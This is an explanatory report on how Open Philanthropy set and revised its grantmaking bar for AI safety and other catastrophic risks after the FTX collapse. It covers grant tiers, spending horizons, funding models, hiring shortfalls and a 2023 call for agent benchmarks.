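### Two separate shocks

The loss of assets and the collapse of the Future Fund both raised the bar, but they had different implications for how much Open Philanthropy should spend on AI safety. The invented proposals from the start of this report show why. In that example, the funder had $10 million and paid for A, B, C and D, which left the bar at 4. Suppose a second funder had been paying for two other projects: G, which costs $3 million and does 9 units of good per dollar, and H, which costs $2 million and does 6.

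| Event | Budget | Grants made | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $10 million | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| The funder loses half its money | $5 million | A, B | 8 |
| The second funder disappears | $10 million | A, G, B, H | 6 |
| Both | $5 million | A, G | 9 |

When the funder loses half its money, it makes fewer grants and does less good. When the second funder disappears, the original funder still spends $10 million, but it replaces C and D with G and H. The good done by its own money rises from 67 million units to 83 million, but the total good done by both funders falls from 106 million to 83 million.

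Open Philanthropy had reason to spend less overall because it had lost assets, and reason to move money towards catastrophic risks because the Future Fund's collapse meant each dollar could now pay for better projects there. Karnofsky did not say how much each contributed to the rise in the bar.

Readers who replied to his post disagreed about what should happen next. One argued that the supply of people, ideas and staff to vet them had not changed, so with less money available, an extra dollar should now do an unusual amount of good. This reader suggested that Open Philanthropy ask the Future Fund's former staff which of their grants they most wanted to save. Another replied that FTX's support did not prove a project deserved Open Philanthropy's, and suggested three months of funding to help people leave weaker projects. Both could be right, since the stranded projects might include many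 excellent ones as well as many that had existed only because money seemed plentiful.

### Help for stranded grantees

On November 16, Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity or building the longtermist community. Grantees could apply if they had not received all the money they were promised, or if they wanted to set aside what they had received to return it to FTX's creditors or customers. People whose plans had been disrupted in other ways could also apply, such as those who had expected part of another grantee's money.

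The form was short, and one applicant said that people were asked to attach what they had sent to the Future Fund instead of writing anything new. Staff promised to prioritize urgent and clearly strong cases and to try to answer the others within six weeks, though borderline cases might take longer. They would judge applications by the same standard as other longtermist grants, while considering the benefits of stability. They expected to reject some, possibly a sizeable fraction.

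Open Philanthropy declined to guarantee to cover grantees if FTX's creditors demanded money back. One reader had suggested a guarantee might be cheap and would spare people a lot of worry. Another pointed out that a guarantee could encourage lawsuits, since creditors have more reason to sue someone whose losses a rich foundation will cover.

In a comment, an Open Philanthropy staff member offered two options to other donors giving at least six figures. They could contribute to the effort, which would in effect replace some of Open Philanthropy's own spending, or they could receive particular kinds of applications, with the applicants' permission.

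Without the numbers of applicants and awards, outsiders can't tell how many good projects FTX's collapse left without a funder, or how many of those Open Philanthropy funded. Five months after the announcement, a reader asked in the comments how many grants the programme had made and for how much, but got no answer there. Open Philanthropy reports giving $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers, but it lists grants to organisations separately and gives no total for them. Berger wrote that the programme had led staff to strong opportunities across the catastrophic risks portfolio.

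The pause lasted until about the end of December. Karnofsky announced that it had ended on January 30, 2023, in Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*. Asked whether existing grantees should expect to lose their funding, he said Open Philanthropy would probably end support for more projects than usual, but would try to give grantees time to plan.

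## How the new bar was set in January 2023

When Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants in November 2022, its staff had no list showing which grants to drop first. By the end of December they had made one by ranking past grants, estimating how much the organisation could afford to spend each year, and choosing a cut-off. Karnofsky published the method in the post announcing the end of the pause, and called it "a very messy, pragmatic exercise". He wanted guidance quickly and a level of spending that the organisation could keep up.

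### Ranking past grants

The ranking covered nearly all longtermist grants from the previous 18 months. Each team lead ranked their own team's grants, and Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team leads but using some judgement of his own. Merging the lists meant comparing AI safety grants with pandemic preparedness grants, which is harder than comparing AI safety grants with each other.

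The staff also added a number of grants that FTX-linked funders had made before they collapsed.

Staff were supposed to rank one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They relied on a mixture of rough impact estimates and grantmakers' intuitions. After a discussion with Bastian Stern, Karnofsky later decided that this rule was slightly wrong, and that a list that will be cut at a budget should be ranked by good per dollar. Suppose the bar is 4 units of good per dollar, a $10 million grant does 6 units per dollar and a $1 million grant does 8. A funder who can make only one of them should choose the large grant, which does 20 million units more than the same money would do at the bar, compared with 4 million more for the small one. But if ten such small grants are available, they do 80 million units for $10 million, while the large grant does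 only 60 million. Karnofsky suspected that most of the rankers had used impact per dollar anyway, because their instructions were vague.

Some grants were ranked in parts, which Karnofsky called "tranches", because the first $1 million of a grant might rank much higher than the next. A higher bar could therefore reduce a grant without ending it, as with the bed net charity in Berger and Favaloro's example.

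With the finished list, the staff could take any total budget and see which past grants it would have covered.

### Working out a yearly budget

To choose a budget, the staff asked how much annual spending would use up the longtermist capital over the next 20 to 50 years. The calculation is the same as for a loan or a pension. If a funder spends the same share *c* of its starting capital at the end of every year, earns a return *r* on whatever is left, and wants to reach zero after *n* years, then

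*c* = *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

The formula comes from adding up the money each payment requires today. A payment due in *t* years requires *c* / (1 + *r*)^*t* now, because the money grows until then. Over *n* years, these amounts total *c* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) / *r*, which must equal 1, the entire starting capital.

Karnofsky assumed a return of 5% a year after inflation. Over 20 years, (1.05)^−20 is about 0.377, so the funder can spend 0.05 / (1 − 0.377), or about 8%, of its starting capital each year. He gave the figures for 20 and 50 years, and the rows for 5 and 10 years use the same formula.

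| Years until the money runs out | Share of starting capital spent each year | Yearly spending from $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | $2.3 billion |
| 10 | 13% | $1.3 billion |
| 20 | 8% | $800 million |
| 50 | 5.5% | $550 million |

Karnofsky called the yearly difference between a 20-year and a 50-year horizon "not huge." A funder with the 20-year horizon spends about 46% more each year, but shortening the horizon from 20 years to 5 nearly triples yearly spending.

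The staff also had to guess how much of Open Philanthropy's money would go to longtermist work. They assumed 30% to 50%, which Karnofsky called conservative. The historical share was about 30%, but the organisation was reconsidering the split and might have gone above 50%. This guess affected the budget slightly more than the horizon did. At the 20-year rate, the longtermist side could spend 2.4% of the organisation's total assets each year with a 30% share, or 4% with a 50% share.

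### The cut-off at tier 4

The staff then divided the ranking into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and added up what it would cost to fund everything in tier 2 and better, tier 3 and better, and so on. They considered a few possibilities and broadly agreed, with what Karnofsky called "a heavy dose of intuition", to fund everything in tier 4 and better. They would also fund tier 5 under certain conditions.

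Under this policy, longtermist spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year pace, which is about 8% of capital a year. The planned rate was therefore about 4%. This is less than the 5% return Karnofsky assumed, so the capital would grow if spending stayed at that rate.

Karnofsky left this room because he expected good opportunities to grow faster than the capital over the next few years. He was unsure what would happen after that, and assumed that both would grow at the same rate for a while. In the long run he wanted to be on pace to spend the money within about 20 years, and he hoped that other funders would have arrived by then. So Open Philanthropy was preparing to refuse grants it would have made in 2022, even though it could still afford them, because Karnofsky expected to need the money for later grants.

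Tier-5 grants had to take little time to investigate, and staff had to recognise that they might stop funding the tier altogether if better opportunities kept appearing. An organisation that hires people with a two-year grant usually expects a renewal, and Karnofsky did not want grantmakers to make implicit promises that they would have to break if the bar rose.

The condition about time is an early sign that staff hours affected which grants Open Philanthropy made. If two projects were equally good value for money, Open Philanthropy would fund the one with simple finances and familiar leaders, but not the one that needed two months of investigation. This would make sense even for a funder with plenty of staff, because a grant right at the bar does barely more good than whatever else the money would buy, and very little work cancels out the gain. The condition therefore shows that Open Philanthropy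 took grantmakers' time into account in January 2023, but not that their time was the main limit on spending.

### How much of the old grantmaking passed

About 40% of the dollars in Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grants over the 18 months would have qualified for tier 4 or better, and about 70% for tier 5 or better. Since staff would fund only some of tier 5, Karnofsky gave 55% as a reasonable single estimate of the share that would have met the new bar. He added that the other 45% were not bad grants, and that the bar had risen for the reasons he gave in November.

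These figures cover the whole longtermist portfolio, and separate figures for AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism could differ widely. One reader, Rubi Hudson, asked for separate figures for individuals and organisations, since individual applicants would want to know how far the bar had risen for them. Karnofsky answered several other questions in March but did not break the figures down.

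Haydn Belfield, another reader, tried to reconstruct the list from Open Philanthropy's public grants database. He counted 142 grants labeled "Longtermism" since the start of July 2021, worth about $235 million. The smallest was $2,400. The ten largest came to $129 million, more than half the total.

| Grant | Area | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | AI | $38.9 million | August 2021 |
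| Alignment projects from the 2021 call | AI | $14.5 million | April 2022 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology, research on AI trends | AI | $13.3 million | March 2022 |
| Californians Against Pandemics, ballot initiative | Biosecurity | $11.1 million | October 2021 |
| Redwood Research | AI | $10.7 million | August 2022 |
| Good Forever Foundation, regranting | Biosecurity | $10.0 million | February 2022 |
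| Redwood Research | AI | $9.4 million | November 2021 |
| Harvard Square coworking space | Effective altruism | $8.9 million | August 2022 |
| Effective Altruism Funds, regranting | Effective altruism | $7.1 million | February 2022 |
| Biosecurity coworking space | Biosecurity | $5.3 million | August 2022 |

Based on Belfield's total, grants worth about $94 million would have reached tier 4 or better, about $70 million would have been in tier 5, and about $70 million below it. The grant to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology alone made up 17% of the money. If a team lead had moved that whole grant from just above the tier-4 line to just below it, or the reverse, the 40% share at tier 4 or better would have changed by 17 percentage points. The percentages therefore depend heavily on a few judgements about large grants.

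The figures also show very little about AI safety. The five AI grants in the table total about $87 million. The $70 million below tier 5 could have been all AI grants, or mostly biosecurity and effective altruism grants.

Belfield read the new policy as requiring, very roughly, that a project be better than the average longtermist grant of the previous 18 months. That's a fair reading if "average" refers to dollars, but it may be quite wrong if it refers to the number of grants. The 132 grants outside the top ten averaged about $800,000, and many more than 55% of them could have passed if a few of the largest ones had failed.

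Despite the higher bar, Karnofsky expected longtermist spending to stay flat or rise in the coming years. At a pass rate of 55%, about $129 million of the $235 million in old grants would have met the new bar, so keeping spending level would have required about $106 million in other grants that met it. Karnofsky thought there were now many more good projects without a funder, partly because FTX had collapsed.

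### The secret tiers

The most popular reply to Open Philanthropy's announcement was a request to publish the full list of tiers, from a commenter connected with Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities. The commenter said that in global health anyone could see where the bar was and roughly which charities cleared it, which made it easier to judge whether a new charity would find funding. For longtermist work, outsiders could see which grants Open Philanthropy had made but not why. They couldn't tell how much depended on expected results and how much on whether staff trusted the people involved. This uncertainty made Charity Entrepreneurship more hesitant to start longtermist organisations, and the commenter said it put off potential founders too.

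If that's true, secrecy may have reduced the supply of good projects, though the commenter gave no examples of organisations that people would have started without it.

Karnofsky did not reply to the request. He had explained in the announcement that he couldn't give much public detail because staff defined the bar by comparison with particular grants. "Tier 4 and above" meant at least as good value for money as the weakest grants in tier 4, and he assumed that investigators knew some of those grants well enough to make the comparison. To do the same, an outsider would need to see the grants and have enough background to understand why staff had put them in that tier.

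Other readers supplied reasons for keeping the list private:

- People would treat a tier as a verdict on an organisation, when the staff had ranked a particular grant.
- One grant could pay for several activities in different tiers.
- Readers would see only part of the information that the staff had used.
- Staff had made the list quickly and probably took most care near the likely cut-off, so a grant's tier might be off by one.

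Peter Wildeford of the research group Rethink Priorities said he would be happy for its tier to be public even if it wasn't very good, and Oliver Habryka said the same for Lightcone. Belfield replied that contacting the 100 to 120 recipients would take a lot of time, much of it from senior people, because most of them would want to see their tier first and perhaps dispute it. David Manheim thought half a dozen examples would provide over 90% of the value, and several organisations had already volunteered in the thread.

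His suggestion answers most of the objection about cost. Good explanations of six grants near the cut-off would have helped applicants more than a list of 142 names and tiers. Telling recipients privately how their grants had ranked would have been easier, and would have helped them judge their chances of renewal. As far as Wildeford knew, Open Philanthropy did not do this.

Karnofsky advised people to apply if in doubt, because strong candidates sometimes underestimated their chances. This makes the funder less likely to miss good projects, but it gives staff more proposals to read.

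### Why nobody could say how far the bar had risen

Karnofsky said a value-based bar would be better in theory. To set one, a funder would estimate the good per dollar of every grant, including those it had not seen yet, and compare each with its "last dollar", as Cotra and her colleagues had tried to do. Open Philanthropy's approach in 2023 was closer to a budget-based bar. It chose a reasonable rate of spending and looked for the cut-off that would produce it.

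The two methods can lead to different grants. Suppose one year the five invented proposals from the start of this report are each half as good as before, so A to E do 5, 4, 2.5, 2 and 1 units of good per dollar. A funder with a value-based bar of 4 funds A and B for $5 million and saves the other $5 million. A funder that spends $10 million every year funds A, B, C and D, and its bar falls to 2. If the proposals are twice as good as before instead, the value-based funder funds all five for $14 million, while the other funder still spends $10 million and rejects E.

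Open Philanthropy's policy combined a budget with a quality standard. Karnofsky used a budget to choose the cut-off, but investigators were then told to fund anything as good as the weakest tier-4 grants. While the cut-off stayed the same, spending could rise if many strong proposals arrived and fall if few did. Annual spending could therefore fall below the planned budget even if staff followed the guidance perfectly.

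Karnofsky had tried to make value-based estimates and had seen several other attempts, but none had given him a recommendation he believed and understood enough to override his informal judgement. He did not think the approach was hopeless, but doing it well would take far more time, and he preferred staff to spend that time finding and assessing grants.

A drawback of using a ranking was that it didn't show how much the bar had risen. When Benjamin Todd asked whether the marginal grant was now two or three times as good as before, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy had no good answer, and that it used a ranking largely because such numbers were hard to produce.

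A ranking puts grants in order but doesn't show how much better one is than the next. Suppose a funder has made five grants of equal size and can now afford only the best three. Both columns below are consistent with the same ranking.

| Rank | Good per dollar if grants are similar | Good per dollar if they differ widely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 9 | 30 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 |
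| 5 | 6 | 1 |

If the grants are similar, the bar rises from 6 to 8, and the funder loses two projects that were nearly as good as the ones it keeps. If the grants differ widely, the bar rises from 1 to 10, and the funder loses very little by dropping the same two projects. The pass rate is 60% in both cases, and Karnofsky's 55% could likewise reflect a small or a very large rise in the bar.

### Should the money last 20 years?

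The day after the announcement, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea asked in the comments why the staff had chosen 20 and 50 years. Many people had recently come to expect very capable AI much sooner, and he wondered whether Open Philanthropy should plan for scenarios in which it spent at least its AI money within 5 to 10 years. Another commenter, Robi Rahman, said it made no sense to spread funding for alignment research over 50 years if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, would arrive in 20.

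Spending everything in 10 years would mean spending about 13% of the starting capital a year, roughly three times the pace Karnofsky had set. Spending it in 5 would mean about 23% a year, nearly six times that pace. Spending slowly risks the money arriving too late. If transformative AI appears after 10 years, a funder on the 20-year schedule still has about 62% of its starting capital, one on the 50-year schedule has about 94%, and one that has spent a steady 4% a year has more than it started with.

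In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that transformative AI could arrive within the decade, though he put the chance at no more than 50%. He was taking at least three months' leave to explore working on AI safety directly.

In March he replied to Cirstea that spending everything within 20 years would not obviously be right, even for someone whose median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was well under 20 years. He expected a "crunch time" shortly before transformative AI, when it would be much clearer what needed doing and extra money could be especially useful. He thought even a 10% to 25% chance of a longer wait was some reason to save money. Faster spending would also require a lower bar, and after "having eyeballed the stack rank" he didn't think the grants below the current bar were good enough, though he said this might change.

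Two attempts to model the problem had already given very different answers. Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, imagined a funder that decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. The funder knows neither when AGI will arrive nor how much research will make it safe. Everyone dies unless it has paid for enough research in time, in which case it can spend any remaining money on other good things. Dickens found that the funder should spend faster if it expects AGI sooner, but that the best rate stayed low. The rate peaked at about 3% a year if the median date for AGI was around 2050, and at 5% if the median was only 10 years away.

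These low rates depend heavily on the value of leftover money. In an earlier version of the model, the funder cared only about preventing extinction and spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything at once. A reader, William Kiely, argued that this version made more sense for an altruist, because a little extra capital after AGI matters far less than whether humanity survives. Dickens had changed the model to see whether short timelines still led to faster spending when the money had other uses. The change was a good test of the direction of the effect, but it makes the 5% ceiling weak evidence for spending slowly.

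*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) assumes that the funder only wants AGI to go well. In its model, money buys research and influence over AI developers, with diminishing returns. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so additional spending raises it slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The paper estimates the following average yearly spending, as a share of capital, for 2022 to 2030.

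| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival in 2030 | Median arrival in 2040 | Median arrival in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer thought funders were then spending at most 3% of their capital a year on AI risk, which is below the lowest figure in the table. The lowest figures are for hard problems with late arrival dates, where it is better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. With an expected arrival in 2030, there is rarely time to do this, and the best spending rates are several times the rate Karnofsky planned.

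The model also included something like Karnofsky's crunch time, a "fire alarm" after which funders know that AGI is close and spend quickly. Cook cited it in March 2023 when he agreed with Karnofsky's reply. If funders could spend 20% of their money in a final year, the model's measure of success rose by 56%. But the alarm also raised the best rate of spending before it went off, which Cook and Corlouer found surprising. Their work therefore supports keeping a reserve for the final period, but not spending slowly until then. A funder that still had 62% of its capital at that point would also need to find recipients for billions of dollars quickly, and have enough staff to vet them.

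Neither model can test Karnofsky's claim that the available grants were too weak. Dickens assumed that money turns into research instantly and at any scale. Cook and Corlouer had to guess how steeply returns diminish, and gentler diminishing returns led to faster spending in their model. Karnofsky had an advantage over all three because he had seen the actual grants. A commenter on Dickens's post had similarly suggested in 2021 that Open Philanthropy based its saving rate on whether it could find good projects, not on AI timelines. Dickens agreed that the ideal rate might be irrelevant if there was nothing more to fund, but he thought it still mattered if the field could grow.

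I find this the weakest part of Karnofsky's reply, though. To justify saving, he needed to know that a dollar spent in crunch time would do more good than a dollar spent on a tier-6 grant in 2023. But the staff's ranking did not measure how much worse the tier-6 grant was than a tier-4 grant, and it included no future grants. He may well have been right that the money would do more good later, but he was relying on the same kind of intuition that had set the cut-off.

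Moskovitz, who supplied most of the money, also wanted to spend more on these risks. On February 25, a reader of Karnofsky's post asked whether longtermist giving might shrink with Berger as sole chief executive, and Moskovitz answered that he expected it to grow. He thought Open Philanthropy was underfunding existential risk, even without giving special weight to future generations, because the FTX Future Fund was gone and he now expected transformative AI sooner. He added that "we weren't at full theoretical budget last year anyway".

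## The 2023 shift toward catastrophic risks and the hiring round

In February 2023, Moskovitz said he expected giving on existential risk to grow. Open Philanthropy's staff were still reviewing how to divide money between the two portfolios, which they had begun doing at the end of 2022. Berger said the trade-off had become much more direct after the organisation lost almost half its assets. He wanted an updated "house view" by the end of 2023 to recommend to Tuna and Moskovitz.

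### A plan to double spending at the same bar

The staff concluded that extra money should go to catastrophic risks if they could find sufficiently cost-effective grants. In March 2024, Berger reported that Open Philanthropy would keep the higher bar it had set after FTX collapsed and aim to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. It had cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations from $350 million in 2022 to $100 million a year, but it planned to maintain or increase giving through its own global health and animal welfare programs. It expected to revisit the split before the end of 2026.

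Berger gave no figure for the catastrophic-risk bar. In his footnote on the subject in Open Philanthropy's review, he explained only that the portfolio had dropped the name "Longtermism" because staff thought AI and pandemics could threaten many people in the near future.

The plan depended on the supply of good grants. Staff estimated that opportunities above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year as more people joined the field, though early evidence suggested that growth was slowing. Doubling spending over three years requires growth of only 26% a year, so if the estimate was right, Open Philanthropy had plenty of room to expand without accepting weaker grants. If growth stopped, it would have to either lower the bar or move the money to another portfolio, and Berger said it had not decided which.

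The review also delayed some work because staff were waiting for an internal decision, as they had been during the November 2022 pause. In March 2023, Open Philanthropy was about to look for someone to run its grantmaking on lead poisoning, but it held off because nobody knew what budgets the review would leave. Lead got a dedicated budget six months later, and Berger came to see the delay as a mistake.

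### Grants near the bar and grants far from it

Berger and Favaloro had made an argument about bed nets and malaria research, and Berger applied it to the two portfolios. He thought most global health grants did about as much good per dollar as the bar required, while catastrophic-risk grants ranged from far above the bar to far below it. In the two invented lists below, every grant costs $10 million and the numbers are units of good per dollar.

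| Rank | Global health | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 100 |
| 2 | 13 | 50 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 25 |
| 4 | 11 | 14 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 11 |
| 6 | 9.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 9 | 1 |
| 8 | 8.5 | 0.3 |

At a bar of 10, the funder makes five grants from each list, totaling $50 million per list. If the bar rises to 12, it makes two global health grants totaling $20 million and four catastrophic risk grants totaling $40 million. If the bar falls to 8, global health gets $80 million and catastrophic risks still get $50 million.

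When the bar rises to 12, catastrophic risks' share of total funding grows from half to two thirds, but their funding still falls by $10 million. Clustering is therefore a reason to cut catastrophic-risk grants less than global health grants after a loss of assets, but not a reason to double them. Doubling them would require more good projects or fewer other funders.

Part of the clustering comes from other donors. Open Philanthropy noted in October 2023 that GiveWell's median projection was for other donors to provide $421 million in 2024, up from about $117 million five years earlier. Those donors could fund many of GiveWell's best programs, so Open Philanthropy's money would mostly affect the programs closest to the bar. AI safety had few other philanthropic funders, so some of its best projects might have received nothing if Open Philanthropy had turned them down. If many more donors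 entered AI safety, Open Philanthropy's AI grants might also cluster near the bar.

The January 2023 ranking fits awkwardly with Berger's view that the grants varied widely in value. Karnofsky estimated that about 45% of the money in recent longtermist grants would have missed the new bar. In the invented list, the bar has to rise from 10 to above 14 to exclude two of the five catastrophic risk grants, and above 25 to exclude three. So either the real bar rose a lot, or many of the old grants had been close to it and the grants varied less than Berger thought. The ranking doesn't show which, because staff didn't assign values to the grants.

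### Does halving the money double the value of the next dollar?

The case for spending more on catastrophic risks relied on the loss of the FTX Future Fund, which more than halved the money staff expected the field to receive in future. To estimate what this did to the value of an extra dollar, Berger assumed that returns were logarithmic:

*V* = *k* ln *F*

Here *F* is the field's total funding, *V* is the good it does, and *k* measures how much the field can do with money. The value of the next dollar is the slope of this curve, *k* / *F*. If expected funding falls from $20 billion to $10 billion, the slope rises from *k* / 20 billion to *k* / 10 billion, so the next dollar does twice as much good. A 1% fall in funding raises the next dollar's value by about 1%.

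Each doubling of funding adds the same amount of good, *k* ln 2. Going from $10 billion to $20 billion therefore does as much good as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, but costs ten times as much.

The formula also shows how Open Philanthropy could spend more without lowering its bar. If the bar is *b*, funders should keep giving until *k* / *F* equals *b*, so the field's total funding should be *k* / *b*. If this total is $20 billion and another funder will provide $12 billion, Open Philanthropy should provide $8 billion. If the other funder disappears, Open Philanthropy can provide all $20 billion, and its last dollar will do as much good as before. It can also spend more if *k* rises because the field has more capable people and better ideas.

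Berger described logarithmic returns as a default for areas where staff had no clear data. In the October 2023 explanation, Open Philanthropy called them a "prior" for work that depends heavily on people, such as research and advocacy. Experts are scarce, so it's reasonable to expect returns to fall faster in such work than for malaria nets. But neither statement includes measurements from AI safety, and the factor of two depends on the curve. If the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the square root of funding, halving the funding raises that value by only 41%, whereas it quadruples if the value is inversely proportional to the square of funding.

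A young field may not follow any of these curves. Early grants can train researchers who later start organisations, so the first $100 million may make the next $100 million more valuable. Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped model allows for this. Losing a funder can make the next dollar less valuable on the early part of such a curve.

It also matters whose money *F* includes, because governments and AI companies pay for safety work too. If they were going to spend another $10 billion on equally useful work, halving philanthropy from $20 billion to $10 billion would cut the total from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the value of the next dollar would rise by 50% instead of 100%.

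Berger himself noted that the argument assumes funders pay for the best projects first. He also thought some FTX-era spending on catastrophic risks had been rash and wasteful. To the extent that the Future Fund would have spent its later billions on weak projects, its collapse left fewer strong projects for Open Philanthropy to fund.

Reviewing past grants could test the curve by showing whether each dollar achieved less as spending grew. Ajeya Cotra (2023), who had led the technical AI safety program since early that year, listed time to evaluate large grants afterwards among the things a good grantmaking team needs. She wrote in *New roles on my team* that her team was nowhere near that standard. The claim that FTX's collapse had made extra money for AI safety "more than twice as valuable" was an assumption, though it was reasonable to think the collapse had increased its value.

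### What changed after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same month that FTX collapsed. Berger considered the surge of interest in AI using Open Philanthropy's three criteria for choosing causes: a problem's importance, neglectedness, and tractability (how much a funder can do about it).

- **Importance:** Some of Berger's colleagues had already expected breakthroughs of this kind and were less surprised. Berger himself came to expect AI to have more transformative effects, which made avoiding bad outcomes more important to him.
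- **Neglectedness:** Catastrophic risks from AI now got plenty of attention in the news, but Berger still saw little philanthropic money for reducing them besides Open Philanthropy's.
- **Tractability:** Governments had begun to act. Berger pointed to new legislation, high-level international meetings, and AI safety institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan.

The work had become more tractable since 2020, when Muehlhauser's team struggled to find people who shared its concerns. Policymakers were now asking about those concerns themselves, and Open Philanthropy's grantees contributed to the UK's AI Safety Summit and the American executive order on AI. But this interest did not resolve the team's doubts about which policies would reduce the risk.

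The attention also brought criticism that Open Philanthropy had too much influence over the debate. Berger replied that its grantees disagreed with one another. He gave the example of two papers, both from groups Open Philanthropy had funded, with conflicting findings on whether language models help people create biological threats. He also wanted more funders to enter the field.

### More staff before more grants

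Berger wrote that the 2023 expansion was "more about staffing than funding". Catastrophic-risk grantmaking hadn't increased much yet, but Open Philanthropy had started a large hiring round so that it could make more grants in later years.

Grantmaking in this portfolio had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of program staff had only doubled, so each staff member was handling about 3.5 times as much money on average. Berger concluded that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly and had too few people to pursue all the opportunities that followed the surge of interest in AI.

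Open Philanthropy also lost its most senior grantmaker on AI. Karnofsky, who had been on leave, left the leadership permanently, and Berger became sole chief executive in July 2023. That October, Cotra and her colleagues answered questions about the hiring round in an online discussion. Muehlhauser said there that the AI teams no longer reported to Karnofsky and that Karnofsky did not approve grants. Karnofsky was working on independent projects, including some on policies that commit AI companies to safeguards as their systems become more capable.

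Howie Lempel, one of the organisation's earliest employees, came back after seven years away to serve as interim manager of the catastrophic-risk teams. Berger admitted that he had almost missed the chance to hire Lempel, because he learned only from Muehlhauser that Lempel was considering his next job.

### A technical team of one

Technical AI safety had the worst staff shortage. Until Max Nadeau joined in October 2023, Cotra was the only person whose main job was to make these grants. The biosecurity and AI governance teams had five people each, and the capacity building team, which brings people into the field, had eight.

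The program's earlier staff, Beckstead, Daniel Dewey and Catherine Olsson, all left for other roles in 2021. Karnofsky then handled the larger grants and Bergal the smaller ones. Cotra moved from research to grantmaking in late 2022 and almost immediately had to work full time on grantees who had lost funding in FTX's collapse. She began running a more normal program in about late January 2023, when most of the old grant programs were closed and the strategy was still unsettled.

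Cotra thought a good team should know the most promising people in its field, hear about most plausible new grantees, and have time to consider many of them properly. Her team had not had time to open an application form or get to know academics who could work on safety. Some promising researchers may therefore have had no practical way to ask Open Philanthropy for money, and a count of rejected proposals would not include their projects.

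She estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical AI safety grants in 2022, and she had recommended a similar amount so far in 2023. She thought this "could pretty readily double or more" with more staff.

However, the program had given considerably less than $25 million a year in the previous several years, when it had more staff. The number of grantmakers didn't set a fixed limit on spending, since one person can still recommend a few large grants to familiar organisations.

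*Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles* (2023) announced more than 20 openings across the catastrophic-risk teams on September 29. It said that staff had turned down potentially promising opportunities because they didn't have time to investigate them, and were probably misallocating tens of millions of dollars in ways that more hours of work could correct. Program officers believed larger teams would make significantly more grants at or above the current bar.

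The announcement also compared a grantmaker's time with a donation. Suppose a proposed $200,000 grant looks about as good as the last dollar the funder will spend, but an investigator correctly finds that it would achieve almost nothing. By stopping the grant, the investigator does as much good as someone who donates $200,000. More staff could therefore be valuable even if total spending stayed the same.

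These posts were job advertisements, so Open Philanthropy had a reason to emphasize how much a new hire could do. Still, the claims were specific, and some were embarrassing. In the October discussion, Muehlhauser said his AI governance team was constantly turning down opportunities for lack of time, and admitted that he should have started expanding it by 2021. He had waited because the team's strategy kept changing and he did not want to hire someone for a job that might disappear. By 2022 he had far more work than he could do, and he hired three people through private rounds.

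### Too few candidates above the hiring bar

Open Philanthropy could not increase its grantmaking capacity with money alone. By late October 2023, about 50 people had applied to Cotra's team and about 100 to Muehlhauser's, though many candidates apply just before the deadline, which Open Philanthropy later extended to November 27. People with the right technical skills often preferred doing research to funding it, and AI companies paid more. Philip Zealley, a recruiter at Open Philanthropy, said the organization had moderately raised the advertised pay for some technical roles and planned a separate pay scale for them.

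The organisation was also very selective. Eli Rose, who worked on capacity building, said that in several past rounds his team would probably have hired nobody if the top one to three candidates had been unavailable. Muehlhauser had seen much the same in about four of his own rounds. Rose tentatively thought the hiring bar had been somewhat too high. If a slightly weaker candidate could have read proposals that otherwise went unread, Open Philanthropy may have missed some good grants by rejecting that person.

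In March 2024, with the round nearly finished, Berger expected it to produce ten to fifteen hires. He hoped this would help the teams catch up with their opportunities, but he worried that too many of the new staff would be junior. Junior hires can investigate applications, but someone still has to train them and decide what the program should fund.

In a forum discussion, a reader of the review thought Open Philanthropy's plan to double spending was far too cautious. The reader guessed that it had spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the past year, less than 1% of the more than $20 billion it could draw on. Doubling would still leave the share below 2%, even though many people who had studied the question expected transformative AI within ten years. Open Philanthropy replied that a lack of staff was, "at least for now", the main reason for the low rate.

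Another comment pointed out that Open Philanthropy could, at least in theory, give away more money per hour of staff time. That would have meant larger grants or quicker investigations, and Berger didn't want to spend more by accepting less cost-effective grants. The bar and the staff shortage could limit spending at the same time, since staff rejected some proposals for falling below the bar and didn't have time to read others.

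### The calls for benchmarks and studies

In November 2023, Cotra's program launched two calls for proposals. The larger one asked for benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring AI systems, to test language-model agents. These agents use a language model to pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser.

Some experts thought such agents might outperform human professionals at nearly everything within five to twenty years, while others expected modest effects on a few industries. Existing benchmarks did little to settle the disagreement because most tested short, self-contained questions. In an earlier forecasting tournament, people worried about AI and sceptics had made the same forecasts for two well-known benchmarks, so better scores on those tests would have given neither group much reason to change its mind.

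Open Philanthropy judged the proposals mainly by three properties:

- **Construct validity:** The tasks should measure real-world impact, preferably by using work that people do in actual jobs. Success at a video game would be hard to interpret.
- **Consequential tasks:** The hardest tasks should matter if an agent can do them, and should normally take a human expert at least a few hours.
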